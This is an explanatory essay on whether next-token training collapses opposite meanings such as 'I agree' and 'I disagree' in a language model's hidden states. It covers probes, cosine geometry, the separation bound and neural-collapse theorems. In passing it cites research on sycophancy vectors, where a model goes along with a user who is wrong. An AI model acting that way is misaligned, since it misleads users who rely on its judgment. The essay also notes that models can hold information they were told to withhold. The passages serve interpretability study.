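# Does next-token training make opposite meanings indistinguishable in a language model's hidden states?

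## The claim and the three things "indistinguishable" can mean

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the text so far. Tokens are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Developers train the model on very large collections of text with one objective, to predict each token from the tokens before it. To make a prediction, the model turns the text into vectors, which are long lists of numbers. Researchers study these vectors to find out what information the model has extracted, such as whether a statement is true or whether a reply agrees with the user.

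One worry about this practice is that the training objective may not separate opposite meanings. "I agree" and "I disagree" can be followed by much the same words, such as "with", "that" and "because". If training rewards only next-token prediction, the model might give both statements nearly the same vector, and anyone looking inside it for agreement would be unable to tell it from disagreement. Part of this worry rests on a theorem, but "the same vector" and "indistinguishable" can each mean several things, and the worry is much more plausible on some readings than on others.

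### How a context becomes a prediction

Language models today are usually decoder-only transformers, which *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes step by step. The model first looks up one vector for each token of the context (the text up to the point of prediction) in a table called the embedding matrix. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention block adds to the vector at every position a weighted sum of information from that position and earlier ones, so a "not" near the start of a sentence can affect the vector at its end. A feed-forward block then adds to each vector a second contribution computed from that vector alone.

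The vector at one layer and one position is a hidden state. A ten-token sentence in a model with 32 layers therefore has 320 of them, and a claim about "the" hidden state of a sentence is incomplete until it names a layer and a position. The final hidden state, which sits at the last layer, is the one the model converts directly into a prediction. Every token v in the vocabulary has its own unembedding vector w(v). Its inner product with the final hidden state h is the token's score, and the softmax function turns all the scores into probabilities:

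P(v | context) = exp(w(v)·h) / Σ exp(w(u)·h), with the sum over every token u in the vocabulary.

Each layer only adds to the vector it receives, so the embedding of the last token remains one term in the sum that makes up h. Suppose one context ends in "agree" and another in "disagree", and each word is a single token. The two embeddings differ, so the final hidden states can be equal only if the layers' additions cancel that difference.

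Training lowers the cross-entropy loss. At each position, this is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, which is about 0.69 for a probability of one half and about 4.6 for one in a hundred. Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models*, regroups this loss by distinct context. In his example, "doctor", "lawyer", "reviewer" or "mother" may follow "She is excellent at her role as a", at different frequencies, but "run" or "and" will not. The tokens that follow a context in the training data form its support set. The regrouped loss equals the entropy of the data (the unpredictability that no model can remove) plus a penalty for every mismatch between the model's probabilities and the observed frequencies. A context's meaning affects the loss only through the tokens that follow it, which is why one might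 worry that training makes opposites indistinguishable.

### Cosines, probes and two kinds of "agreement direction"

Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors: cos(a, b) = a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖). It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. It doesn't depend on their lengths. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026) points out that most deployed language-processing systems treat two texts as similar when their vectors have a high cosine.

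A linear probe is a classifier fitted to labeled hidden states. For each hidden state h, it computes w·h + b, where w is a weight vector and b is a constant, and assigns a label by the sign of the result, so the boundary between the two labels is flat. The name goes back to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026), a typical recent example, fits a logistic classifier to the hidden state at a sentence's last token, with a penalty on large weights.

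A successful linear probe shows that information can be read linearly from the hidden states, but not that the model uses it. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) lists the fact that the method is correlational among the standard criticisms, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) still warns against concluding too much from the presence of information alone.

Both tools often use averages. The category mean for agreement, A, is the average hidden state over many texts that express agreement, and D is the same for disagreement. The contrast direction is their difference, A − D. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (Zeng, Subramani and colleagues, 2026) builds a contrast for emotion from 100 pairs such as "a person is happy" and "a person is sad", subtracting within each pair and averaging the results. *The Geometry of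 Truth* (2023) uses both the means and the vector between them. It scales a probe's direction so that adding it to the average hidden state for false statements gives a state that the probe scores the same as the average for true statements.

"The agreement direction" can mean either A or A − D, and the two behave very differently. *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues, 2023) describes a category mean as αf + b, where f is the feature that the texts share and b is an offset common to practically everything the model processes. The researchers took the mean hidden state for fantasy, science fiction and sports stories at layer 29 of GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model, and listed the vocabulary tokens whose vectors best matched each mean. All three genres gave the same five tokens, beginning with "unthinkable" and "enormous". After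 the researchers subtracted the average over general training text, fantasy gave "enchanted" and "mystical", science fiction gave "interstellar", and sports gave "victorious". The original means already contained the genre information, but the large offset hid it. A contrast such as A − D doesn't need this separate subtraction, because the offset cancels.

The same ambiguity makes published cosines easy to misread. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) reports a cosine of about 0.99 in the early layers of a Qwen model between a vector for genuine agreement (the user is right) and one for sycophantic agreement (the user is wrong and the model goes along). Each vector is derived by contrasting texts that show the behaviour with texts that don't. The cosine therefore compares two kinds of agreement, and it doesn't show that agreement and disagreement coincide.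 The model's states already separate agreement from disagreement in those same layers.

For the two category means themselves, the relation between cosine and contrast is elementary geometry:

‖A − D‖² = ‖A‖² + ‖D‖² − 2 ‖A‖ ‖D‖ cos(A, D).

If both means have length r, the contrast between them has length r√(2(1 − cos)), so the cosine fixes only the ratio of the contrast's length to r. At a cosine of 0.99, means of length 100 are still about 14 apart. Whether 14 is a lot depends on how widely individual states scatter around their means, which the cosine doesn't measure. Long means are also normal. According to *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026), the average of the mean states for all token types in GPT-2 grows from length 35 to length 379 across the layers. At the last layer, the mean for a single token type is, on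 average, only 0.3 times that length away from the overall average.

### Three senses of "indistinguishable"

With these definitions, the claim that opposites become indistinguishable splits into three claims of very different strength.

- Aligned means: the category means of the opposites point almost the same way, so cos(A, D) is close to 1.
- Linear inseparability: no linear probe can reliably sort hidden states into the two categories.
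- Identical states: each text has exactly the same hidden state as its opposite, so that no method of any kind could tell them apart from the state alone.

If the two states in every pair were identical, the other two kinds of indistinguishability would follow. A and D would be averages of the same vectors, so they would be equal and have a cosine of 1 (assuming they are not zero). A probe would compute the same number for both members of every pair and give them the same label. That label would be right for one and wrong for the other, so the probe's accuracy would be 50% whatever its weights.

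Aligned means, however, don't imply that the states are linearly inseparable or identical. Two tight clusters of states that are far from the origin and a short distance apart have almost parallel means. A probe whose weight vector lies along A − D can still separate them, because their shared offset adds the same amount to every score and the constant b cancels it. Since the probe can separate the clusters, the states are not identical.

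Hidden states can differ even when no straight line separates the categories. Suppose agreement occupies two opposite corners of a square and disagreement the other two. The category means coincide, and the best straight line classifies only three of the four corners correctly, but multiplying the two coordinates (measured from the centre) distinguishes the categories perfectly. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar result in a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for black versus white stones reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "my stone" versus "your stone" reached 99% at the fourth of seven layers. Ownership and whose turn it is together determine a stone's colour, so the poor first result did not mean that the model lacked information about the stones' colours.

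Strictly identical states look unlikely on mathematical grounds. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) argues that different prompts lead to different hidden states. But a difference in the tenth decimal place would satisfy injectivity and be of little use to anyone fitting a probe to noisy data. The interesting claim is therefore that the states are approximately identical, so close that the difference doesn't matter in practice.

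### The argument in four premises

The case for the claim runs as follows.

1. The same words follow opposite statements.
2. Training gives contexts with the same continuations the same direction.
3. Hidden states keep nothing beyond what the next token needs.
4. When two categories have nearly identical directions, nothing can tell them apart.

Therefore, next-token training makes opposites indistinguishable in the hidden states.

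Premises 1 and 2 together imply that the two category means are aligned. Premise 3 rules out the possibility that the distinction survives in some part of the state that the prediction does not depend on. Premise 4 connects this geometry to whether the distinction can be detected. Anyone who treats a high cosine between two category means as enough to show that the meanings are indistinguishable is relying on premise 4 alone.

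Premise 1 is false if different tokens follow "I agree" and "I disagree" or, on a stricter reading, if the same tokens follow them with different frequencies. It is also unclear what "the same words" should refer to. Thrampoulidis assumes that contexts recur in a large training set with various continuations, and considers it improbable that every context has just one. Two years later, *Structure Before Collapse* (Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis, 2026) starts from nearly the opposite observation, that a long context is very unlikely to appear twice with different next tokens. The recorded support set of a long context is then a single token, so two opposite contexts share a support set only if their next tokens happen to match. A defender of premise 1 has to specify whether it concerns short phrases, long contexts or the continuations that would be plausible in general.

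Premise 2 is supported by a theorem in *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction*. Zhao, Behnia and colleagues (2024) prove that the vectors of two contexts with the same support set converge to the same direction, so that their cosine tends to 1, even if the frequencies within the set differ. The proof uses an idealised setting in which context vectors can take any value and training approaches the entropy floor. *Probability Signature* (2025) provides a looser illustration, in which tokens such as "/a" and "/b", which mostly precede "*" or ")", have very similar embedding vectors. The premise is false if contexts with the same support set keep clearly different directions in models trained in practice. The theorem also covers only the final hidden state, and Lee and colleagues warn against applying such last-layer results to the middle layers, where probes for sentiment tend to work best.

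The purest form of premise 3 is neural collapse, first described in image classifiers. Late in training, all inputs with the same label share one representation, and different labels are equally far apart, so cars are as far from trucks as from dogs. The premise is false if some hidden state carries information about its context that the next-token probabilities do not require. One way to check is to feed a model sequences from a process with known hidden variables and fit probes for those variables. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) does this, with next-token probabilities as the rival explanation. The choice of process matters because in one that the study uses, Mess3, the probe targets and the next-token probabilities are linearly equivalent, so no linear probe could distinguish them. Information that a model withholds from its output would also count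 against the premise. *What do your logits know?* (2026) cites earlier work that found, in a model's intermediate states, facts it had been instructed not to reveal.

Premise 4 is false if a probe, or the model's own output layer, separates categories whose directions nearly coincide. It is already false as a general claim, because categories with aligned means can still be linearly separable. It could still hold empirically if the contrast between opposites in real models is small compared with the scatter around each mean. Testing this requires comparing cosines with another measure. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* compares the cosine distance between hidden states with the difference between the resulting next-token predictions, using the senses of ambiguous words in three models, from GPT-2 Small to Qwen2.5-32B. It concludes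 that late-layer cosine distances can understate how much the predictions differ.

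## What the next-token loss requires of the final hidden state

Premise 2 is that training makes the final hidden state h point in the same direction for contexts with the same continuations. We can use simple algebra to work out how far apart two final states must be for the model to predict correctly after both contexts. It is harder to work out where training puts them, and the answers so far are theorems about idealised training.

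### How small a difference is enough

The score of token v is w(v)·h. For two tokens a and b in the same context, the sum in the softmax cancels and leaves

log [P(a | context) / P(b | context)] = (w(a) − w(b))·h.

The left-hand side is the log-odds of a against b. Now take two contexts with final states h₁ and h₂, and call the difference between their log-odds δ. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

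(w(a) − w(b))·(h₁ − h₂) = δ.

An inner product is never larger than the product of the two vectors' lengths, so

‖h₁ − h₂‖ ≥ |δ| / ‖w(a) − w(b)‖.

This separation bound applies to any model that computes its scores this way, regardless of training data or optimiser. Each pair of tokens gives its own bound, and the two states must satisfy all of them.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose "with" is four times as likely as "that" after "I agree", and the two words are equally likely after "I disagree". The log-odds are log 4 and log 1, which differ by δ = 1.39. If the unembedding vectors of "with" and "that" are 1.5 apart, the final states must be at least 0.92 apart. If both states have length 50, that gap is an angle of about one degree, so the model can get the odds exactly right after both phrases even when the cosine between the states is 0.9998.

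Two hidden states can give very different predictions even when the angle between them is small. If the odds differ by a factor of 10,000, δ rises to 9.21 and the minimum gap to 6.14, which still allows a cosine of 0.992 between states of length 50. In special cases the angle can be zero. Doubling the length of h doubles every log-odds, so two states can point in exactly the same direction if, for every pair of tokens, the odds in one context are the square of the odds in the other (16 to 1 against 4 to 1, for example). Because the bound is only a minimum, it shows that a high cosine is compatible with correct predictions, but not whether trained models have one.

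The same example shows why premise 4 fails as a general claim. A linear probe with weight vector w(a) − w(b) gives 1.39 for "I agree" and 0 for "I disagree", so a boundary at 0.69 separates the two states even though their cosine similarity is 0.9998. The probe would classify all expressions of agreement and disagreement correctly if the odds of "with" against "that" were above 2 to 1 after every expression of agreement and below 2 to 1 after every expression of disagreement.

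Suppose the two phrases are equally common, the next word is always "with" or "that", and the model gives both phrases the same final state. Its best shared prediction is then 65% "with" and 35% "that", which adds about 0.05 to an unavoidable loss of about 0.60. Training therefore pushes the two states apart, but only modestly, and a one-degree angle between them is enough to remove all of the extra loss.

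### When two final states are identical

If two contexts have the same final hidden state, the model gives every token the same probability after both. So even if the same words are plausible after "I agree" and "I disagree", the two can share a final hidden state only if the model's predictions match across the whole vocabulary, including rare words.

If the centred unembedding matrix W̃ has full column rank, two final hidden states h₁ and h₂ are identical if and only if they give the same probability to every next token. Each row of W̃ is one token's unembedding vector minus the average unembedding vector. Adding the same number to every score leaves the softmax output unchanged, so h₁ and h₂ give the same probabilities exactly when W̃(h₁ − h₂) = 0. With full column rank, W̃ maps only the zero vector to zero, so h₁ must equal h₂.

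Full column rank requires more tokens than dimensions. GPT-2 Small easily meets this requirement, with 50,257 tokens and 768 dimensions, but only a calculation on the actual matrix can confirm that it has full column rank. If it does, the final state and the next-token distribution determine each other. The state then contains no information that the distribution lacks, which may seem to prove premise 3 for the last layer.

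But the distribution can contain a lot of information, because the equations involve log-probabilities, which can differ widely even for tokens that almost never occur. If a token has a probability of one in a million after one phrase and one in a billion after the other, its log-probability differs by 6.9, five times the δ of the example above. The loss hardly depends on either probability, so a model could use the scores of very unlikely tokens to record whether the speaker agreed and still predict almost as well.

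Near-identity also depends on how W̃ treats different directions. Let s be its smallest singular value, which is the least that W̃ stretches any vector of length 1. Then

‖h₁ − h₂‖ ≤ ‖W̃(h₁ − h₂)‖ / s,

where the numerator measures how much the two sets of log-probabilities differ, apart from a constant shift. If s is large, similar log-probabilities force the states to be close together. If s is small, the states can be far apart even though the predictions are practically the same.

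### Where gradient descent leads with fixed context vectors

The separation bound permits many arrangements, some with nearly parallel states and others with widely separated ones. The arrangement a model reaches depends on how developers train it. The basic method is gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the parameters by a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest.

Thrampoulidis analysed the simplest version, with fixed context vectors, where gradient descent adjusts only the unembedding vectors. For the loss to reach the entropy of the data, the log-odds among the tokens in each context's support set must match the observed frequencies, which finite vectors can achieve. Every token outside the support set must also have a probability of zero, which softmax never outputs for finite scores. The model can only approach zero by making the scores of the supported tokens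 larger and larger relative to the rest. If they lead by 10, each unsupported token has a probability of at most e⁻¹⁰, or about 1 in 22,000.

The weights split into two parts. One converges to finite values that reproduce the observed log-odds. The other grows without limit, gives all the supported tokens of a context equal scores, and approaches the direction with the largest possible margin between supported and unsupported tokens. Token frequencies affect only the finite part, and the growing part eventually becomes much larger, so the direction of the weights comes to depend only on which tokens follow which contexts, not on how often they do.

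Thrampoulidis proves this on the assumption that some set of weights can meet both requirements. Such weights exist if the context vectors are linearly independent and have more dimensions than there are distinct contexts, but a corpus contains far more contexts than a hidden state has dimensions. A more basic limitation is that the theorem treats the context vectors as fixed. In that setting, the vectors for "I agree" and "I disagree" don't move during training, so the theorem can't show whether training brings them together.

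### When the context vectors can move

Researchers study this with the unconstrained features model, which drops the network and optimises the last-layer vectors directly, as if each were a free parameter. *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* (Zhu, Ding and colleagues, 2021) justifies this simplification on the grounds that a large enough network can produce almost any last-layer vector for any input.

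In *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction*, Zhao and colleagues apply this idea to language. They give every distinct context j one free vector h(j), collect these vectors as the columns of a matrix H and the unembedding vectors as the rows of a matrix W, and minimise

cross-entropy(WH) + (λ/2)‖W‖² + (λ/2)‖H‖².

The two added terms penalise long vectors. The limit of the solution as λ shrinks to zero serves as a stand-in for very long training.

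This setup represents each context only by the frequencies of its next tokens. "I agree" and "I disagree" are two columns in a table of these frequencies, and the table doesn't record that the phrases share a first word or that one negates the other. Any similarity between their vectors must therefore come from the frequencies in the table.

The matrix of scores again splits into two parts:

WH ≈ L_in + R · L_mm, where R grows without limit as λ goes to zero.

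L_in is finite and reproduces the log-odds of the tokens in each support set. L_mm is the matrix with the smallest nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values) that gives all tokens in a context's support set the same score and all other tokens scores at least 1 lower, so it depends only on the support sets.

Contexts with the same support set end up with parallel hidden states because of a symmetry. Two such contexts impose identical constraints on their columns of L_mm, so swapping the two columns of a solution gives another solution. The nuclear norm is convex, so the average of the two solutions is at least as good as either, and in that average the two columns are equal. The cosine between the two contexts' hidden states therefore tends to 1. *Learning Representations through Token Prediction* (2026) gives a related theorem about the embeddings of single tokens.

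Premise 2 is therefore correct in this setting, even if the two contexts have different probabilities over their shared next tokens. But the final conclusion of the argument doesn't follow. For any two tokens a and b in the support set, the solution still satisfies

(w(a) − w(b))·h(j) = log(observed frequency of a / observed frequency of b).

The states cannot merge while these frequencies differ. In the invented example, δ stays at 1.39. If the component the states share grew, raising their length from 50 to 500, and the unembedding vectors stayed 1.5 apart, the cosine between the states could rise from 0.9998 to 0.999998. The gap between them would still have to be at least 0.92, and the same linear probe would still separate the phrases.

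Small transformers behave roughly as the theorem predicts when researchers make its conditions hold. Zhao and colleagues trained a four-layer model on about 400 distinct five-word contexts from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. They limited the vocabulary to 104 words, used 128 dimensions, and trained until the loss was within about 0.0001 of its lower bound. Contexts with the same support set had closely aligned vectors. The contexts "boy named Timmy. Timmy" and "kid called Lilly. She" are followed by similar words, and their vectors were also closely aligned.

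The 2024 paper proves that such contexts move to a shared direction in the limit as the penalty goes to zero. It calls the extension to gradient descent a heuristic, because no one had shown that the two are equivalent for non-convex problems of this kind. Zhao's 2025 University of British Columbia thesis, *The implicit geometry of language*, nevertheless describes the result as a proof about gradient descent.

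### What the theorem implies for "I agree" and "I disagree"

If exactly the same tokens follow both phrases in the training data, the theorem applies and the phrases' final hidden states become parallel in the limit. The states could be identical only if every token were also equally frequent after both phrases.

If a single token follows one phrase and never the other, the support sets differ and the theorem no longer promises a cosine of 1. It would be odd if one stray word mattered much, and the researchers' own rule of thumb suggests that it doesn't. They approximate the geometry of the context vectors by the centred support matrix. This is a table with a 1 wherever a token follows a context and a 0 elsewhere, from which they subtract each column's average. For support sets that are small compared with the vocabulary, the rule amounts to

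cosine ≈ (number of shared next tokens) / √(n₁n₂),

where n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two support sets. Two phrases with 100 possible next tokens each, 90 of them in common, would have a cosine of about 0.90. With 50 in common, it would be about 0.50. On this approximation, the cosine between opposites measures how far their lists of next words overlap, and their meanings affect it only by changing those lists.

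A support set does not distinguish between a token that followed "I agree" once in the whole corpus and one that followed it a million times. The two affect the loss very differently, and for any realistic length of training, a one-in-a-million continuation is hardly distinguishable from one that never occurs. The theorem depends on a strict distinction between supported and unsupported tokens, which only matters in the limit of infinite training.

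Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, examine which distinctions such a geometry contains. They apply singular value decomposition to the centred support matrix, which separates it into patterns ranked by strength. In one of their datasets, each sentence gives an attribute, as in "The organism that grows roots is", and the next word is an organism. The strongest pattern separates plants from animals, and the next separates mammals from other animals. A two-layer transformer learned these distinctions in a similar order. Broad categories such as "animals" appeared by epoch 20 (20 passes through the data), while "lives in water" appeared between epochs 40 and 200. The researchers also show that, with squared error instead of cross-entropy and small initial values, a pattern with singular value σ appears after a time proportional to 1/σ.

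Two contexts with the same support set have the same value in each of these patterns, so no pattern can separate them. If their support sets differ slightly, a pattern can separate them, and its strength depends on how many contexts and tokens it involves. If agreement and disagreement differed only in a few rare next words, the pattern separating them would be weak, and the model would learn it late.

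A language model might not learn a weak contrast between opposites at all. The theory assumes at least as many dimensions as tokens in the vocabulary, and language models normally have far fewer. Zhao and Thrampoulidis hypothesise that such a model keeps only the strongest patterns, as many as it has dimensions. They support this with one preliminary experiment on synthetic data, again using squared error. If they are right, the model would drop weak contrasts between opposites, which is perhaps the best theoretical reason to worry that next-token training makes opposites indistinguishable. But these patterns describe which words follow a context, so a contrast in how often the same words follow can still remain in the finite part of the scores.

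Their clusters from TinyStories suggest that these groupings have little to do with attitude. Contexts that end in "want to", "like to", "love to" and "have to" fall into one group, alongside a group of infinitive verbs that can follow them. "Hate to" would probably join the same group, because the same verbs can follow it.

### Neural collapse and contexts with a single next word

So far, each context has had several possible next tokens. This is reasonable for a short context like "I agree", but long contexts rarely recur, so most of them have only one next token. In *Structure Before Collapse*, Zhao and colleagues point out that this makes next-token prediction resemble ordinary classification with one correct label per input, which is the setting of neural collapse.

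In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020), Papyan, Han and Donoho trained three types of image classifier on seven datasets with equal numbers of images per class, and continued long after the networks classified nearly every training image correctly. The final-layer features of the images in each class collapsed to their mean. Once the overall average was subtracted, the class means had equal lengths and equal angles between them. The classifier's weight vectors, which correspond to a language model's unembedding vectors, lined up with these class means.

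The size of the angle follows from the symmetry. Take K vectors of length 1 that sum to zero and have the same cosine c between every pair. The squared length of their sum is K + K(K − 1)c, and since the sum is zero,

c = −1/(K − 1).

Two classes point in opposite directions, three are 120 degrees apart, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens the cosine between any two is −0.00002, which is practically a right angle. Zhu and colleagues prove that, with a penalty on large weights and at least as many dimensions as classes, every best solution of the unconstrained features model spaces the classes this way. They also prove that the loss has no other local minima, so any method that can escape saddle points will reach one of these solutions.

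When the label is the next token, neural collapse groups final hidden states by next token, regardless of meaning. If one long passage ends in "I agree" and another ends in "I disagree", but "with" comes next in both, they have the same final state. If two long passages both end in "I agree", but "with" follows one and "that" follows the other, their final states, after centring, are as far apart as those of any two passages with different next tokens.

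Under full collapse, opposites would be hard to tell apart. In the invented example, the next word is "with" 80% of the time and "that" 20% of the time after agreement, and each 50% of the time after disagreement. Every state would sit at one of two points, the "with" point or the "that" point. The most accurate probe would label the first "agreement" and the second "disagreement", and would be right 65% of the time if the two categories were equally common. For a large vocabulary, the category means A and D would have a cosine of about 0.86 after centring.

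For the short phrases that had many possible next tokens, the same frequencies gave a cosine of up to 0.9998, and a probe never failed to distinguish the opposites. The opposites are harder to distinguish under collapse, even though the cosine is lower, because the individual states are split between the two points, and each category has states at both.

The 65% prediction applies to the training passages, whose next tokens the model has effectively memorised. For a new passage, a model can't determine which word the writer chose, and neural collapse theory, which describes training data, doesn't predict where the final state will be.

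A normal language model also has too few dimensions for the exact geometry. *Generalizing and Decoupling Neural Collapse via Hyperspherical Uniformity Gap* (2023) states that K equally separated class means need at least K − 1 dimensions. With fewer, the paper's hypothesis is that the class means spread out evenly over a sphere. *Generalized Neural Collapse for a Large Number of Classes* (Jiang, Qu and colleagues, 2023) proves a version of this for fixed-length vectors, under certain conditions on K and the number of dimensions. The solution maximizes the smallest margin between any class and the rest. The angles are then no longer all equal, but the labels still determine the grouping.

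### Which assumptions real training breaks

The algebraic results need very little. The theorems about training need a lot, and language models violate most of it.

| Result | What it assumes | What holds in language models |
|---|---|---|
| Separation bound | Scores are inner products that pass through a softmax | Holds for the standard design |
| Equal probabilities imply equal final states | The centred unembedding matrix has full column rank | Plausible with more tokens than dimensions; one has to check each model |
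| Weights split into a finite and a growing part (Thrampoulidis) | Fixed context vectors, gradient descent, and weights that can fit the data exactly | Training changes the context vectors too, and developers mostly use other optimisers, such as Adam |
| Same support set, same direction (Zhao and colleagues, *Implicit Geometry*) | Free context vectors, at least as many dimensions as tokens, a vanishing penalty, and a loss at its floor | None of these holds |
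| Equal-angle neural collapse (Zhu and colleagues) | Free context vectors, one label per context, equally common labels, at least K dimensions | Long contexts mostly have one label; the other assumptions fail |

The most important of these violations for opposites is probably that training stops early. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge in *Implicit Geometry* that state-of-the-art models do not reduce the loss to the entropy of the data. The growing part of the scores then stays finite, and so does its size relative to the part that contains the frequencies. Two phrases with the same support set may have similar directions when training stops, but the theorem does not quantify the similarity.

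Normalisation adds a further limit. Transformers typically rescale the hidden state just before the unembedding, and Zhao and colleagues suspect that this is why the context vectors in their transformers grew more slowly than in the idealised model. If two final states have the same length r, the separation bound becomes a ceiling on their cosine:

cos(h₁, h₂) ≤ 1 − δ² / (2r²‖w(a) − w(b)‖²).

If r and the unembedding vectors are fixed, this ceiling is below 1 whenever the odds differ. With r still fixed, the cosine can approach 1 only if the unembedding vectors keep moving apart, which any penalty on large weights discourages.

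The assumption of free context vectors is harder to assess, because dropping it could change the result in either direction. A real network computes all its context vectors with the same parameters. The final state is a sum that includes the last token's embedding, which tends to keep "I agree" and "I disagree" apart. But "I do agree" and "I do not agree" end in the same token and share most of their text, so a network that handles similar inputs similarly might place them close together even if different words followed them. The theorems don't account for either effect because they don't model the input text.

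Unequal label frequencies, by contrast, do little to preserve meaning in the hidden states. Zhao and colleagues report in *Structure Before Collapse* that existing theory covers data where each input has one label and some labels are more common than others. The angles between hidden states then depend on how common each label is, but labels are still the only source of similarity.

The theorems' restriction to the last layer matters because the pressure to keep only information about the next token is strongest there. The model uses the final state at each position only to predict the next token. If a word twenty tokens later depends on whether the speaker said "agree" or "disagree", the hidden states of earlier layers have to carry that information.

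## Whether opposites are followed by the same words

In idealised training, contexts with the same support set end up with parallel hidden states. This applies to opposites only if the same words follow them (premise 1). Linguists have long known that opposites appear in similar surroundings, which makes the premise sound plausible but doesn't establish it, because a word's surroundings also include the text before it.

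### Why antonyms look alike in text

According to the distributional hypothesis, words that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. Hénot-Mortier, in *Shallowly accurate but deeply confused*, credits the idea to the linguist Zellig Harris (1954). It works well for synonyms such as "doctor" and "physician", but antonyms also occur in similar contexts despite having opposite meanings. Hénot-Mortier cites Charles and Miller (1989) and Justeson and Katz (1991) for this observation. Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, call it the distributional paradox of antonyms and give the example of "happy" and "sad", which both occur with "person", "feeling" and "day".

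Luisto (2026), in *A visual observation on the geometry of UMAP projections*, uses the linguist Lynne Murphy's definition of antonyms as words that share all their contextually relevant properties except one. This definition makes the paradox less surprising. "Hot" and "cold" both describe temperature, so either can describe coffee, weather or hands.

Luisto compared antonym pairs with synonym pairs in several sets of word vectors, including those from the language model BERT and the older systems word2vec and GloVe. The cosine similarities of the two kinds of pair had much the same distribution. This supports the old observation that antonyms appear in similar contexts. But all three systems learn from the words on both sides of a position, so the result can't show whether antonyms share the words that follow them or only the words that come before.

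### The text before a word and the text after it

A next-token model treats the word "agree" first as a possible prediction and then, once it has read the word, as context. After "I", the score for "agree" depends on the word's unembedding vector, which training shapes through the texts that precede the word. Once the model has read "agree", the word affects the hidden state, and training shapes the final hidden state through the words that come next.

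Two words can appear after similar text but be followed by different words, or the reverse. Much the same text can come before "a" and "an", but different words follow them because "an" goes before a vowel sound. The reverse is largely true of "is" and "are". "He" comes before "is" and "they" before "are", but "happy", "not" and "going" can follow either.

*Learning Representations through Token Prediction* proves a theorem about words as targets. By Bayes' rule,

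P(context | token) = P(token | context) · P(context) / P(token),

so a model that predicts tokens accurately also determines, for each token, how likely each context is to precede it. With softmax scores, the token's own vector is the only thing that makes this distribution differ from one token to another. The distance between two tokens' vectors therefore has to reflect how much their distributions over contexts differ.

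The theorem measures this difference by the Hellinger distance H, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. If predictions are perfect, two tokens with vectors w(a) and w(b) satisfy

1 − exp(−m²‖w(a) − w(b)‖² / 8) ≤ H² ≤ 1 − exp(−M²‖w(a) − w(b)‖² / 8).

The constants m and M are lower and upper bounds on how much the difference between two tokens' scores varies across contexts, relative to the distance between their vectors. Two tokens get the same vector if and only if they have exactly the same distribution over contexts.

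If this applied exactly to "agree" and "disagree", the model could never give one a higher probability than the other, because equal vectors always give equal scores. But after "You're absolutely right, I", the word "agree" is much more likely than "disagree", and a model can only predict this if the two vectors differ.

Differences in frequency also keep the vectors apart. Suppose two words have identical distributions over contexts, but one is four times as common. By Bayes' rule, it is then four times as likely in every context, so the log-odds between the two words are always log 4. Equal vectors would give log-odds of zero, unless the model has a separate frequency term for each token. The theorem excludes this case by requiring the score difference between any two distinct vectors to vary across contexts. Opposites often differ in frequency. Hénot-Mortier looked up 107 pairs of opposite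 adjectives in a list of word frequencies on the web and found that the positive adjectives were generally more common than their negative partners.

The paper tests the theory on an artificial language of 48 tokens in 16 groups. The three tokens in each group appear in the same contexts, but at different frequencies, and the next token depends on the previous three. A small transformer learned from 500,000 examples without any information about the groups. Across the 120 pairs of groups, the distance between the groups' average vectors had a rank correlation of 0.79 with the true difference between their contexts.

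The simulation supports the general idea better than it supports the theorem's numerical bounds. When predictions are imperfect, the bounds on H loosen by √(ε/p), where ε is the average prediction error and p is the frequency of the rarer token. The lowest error the paper reports for its transformers is 0.074. At that error, the bounds loosen by about 1.9 for a token of average frequency (1 in 48). Since H can't exceed 1, they rule nothing out. Most words in a real vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens are rarer, so the bounds would be looser still unless the prediction error were extremely small.

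The "context" in this theorem is the text before the token being predicted. The theorem could explain why "agree" and "disagree" have similar unembedding vectors, but it doesn't support premise 1, which is about what happens after the model has read one of them.

### "I agree" and "I disagree", one position at a time

Suppose someone claims that a new road will help local shops, and two people reply. One says, "I agree with this claim because sales will rise, although the noise may put some people off. Overall, the claim is right." The other says, "I disagree with this claim because sales will fall, although the extra parking may attract some people. Overall, the claim is wrong." The table follows the two replies from left to right. Its entries are judgments about ordinary English, not counts from a training corpus.

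| Text so far | After agreement | After disagreement | Same next words? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I agree" / "I disagree" | "with", "that", "because" | "with", "that", "because" | Mostly, perhaps at different frequencies |
| "... with" | "this", "you", "the" | "this", "you", "the" | Nearly |
| "... this claim because" | "sales", "the", "it" | "sales", "the", "it" | Nearly |
| "... sales will" | "rise" | "fall" | No |
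| "... although the" | a drawback, such as "noise" | a benefit, such as "extra parking" | No |
| "... Overall, the claim is" | "right" | "wrong" | No |

Before the first row, each person has said only "I". The two texts are identical, so the model's hidden states are too. At this point, "agree" and "disagree" are only words the model might have to predict next.

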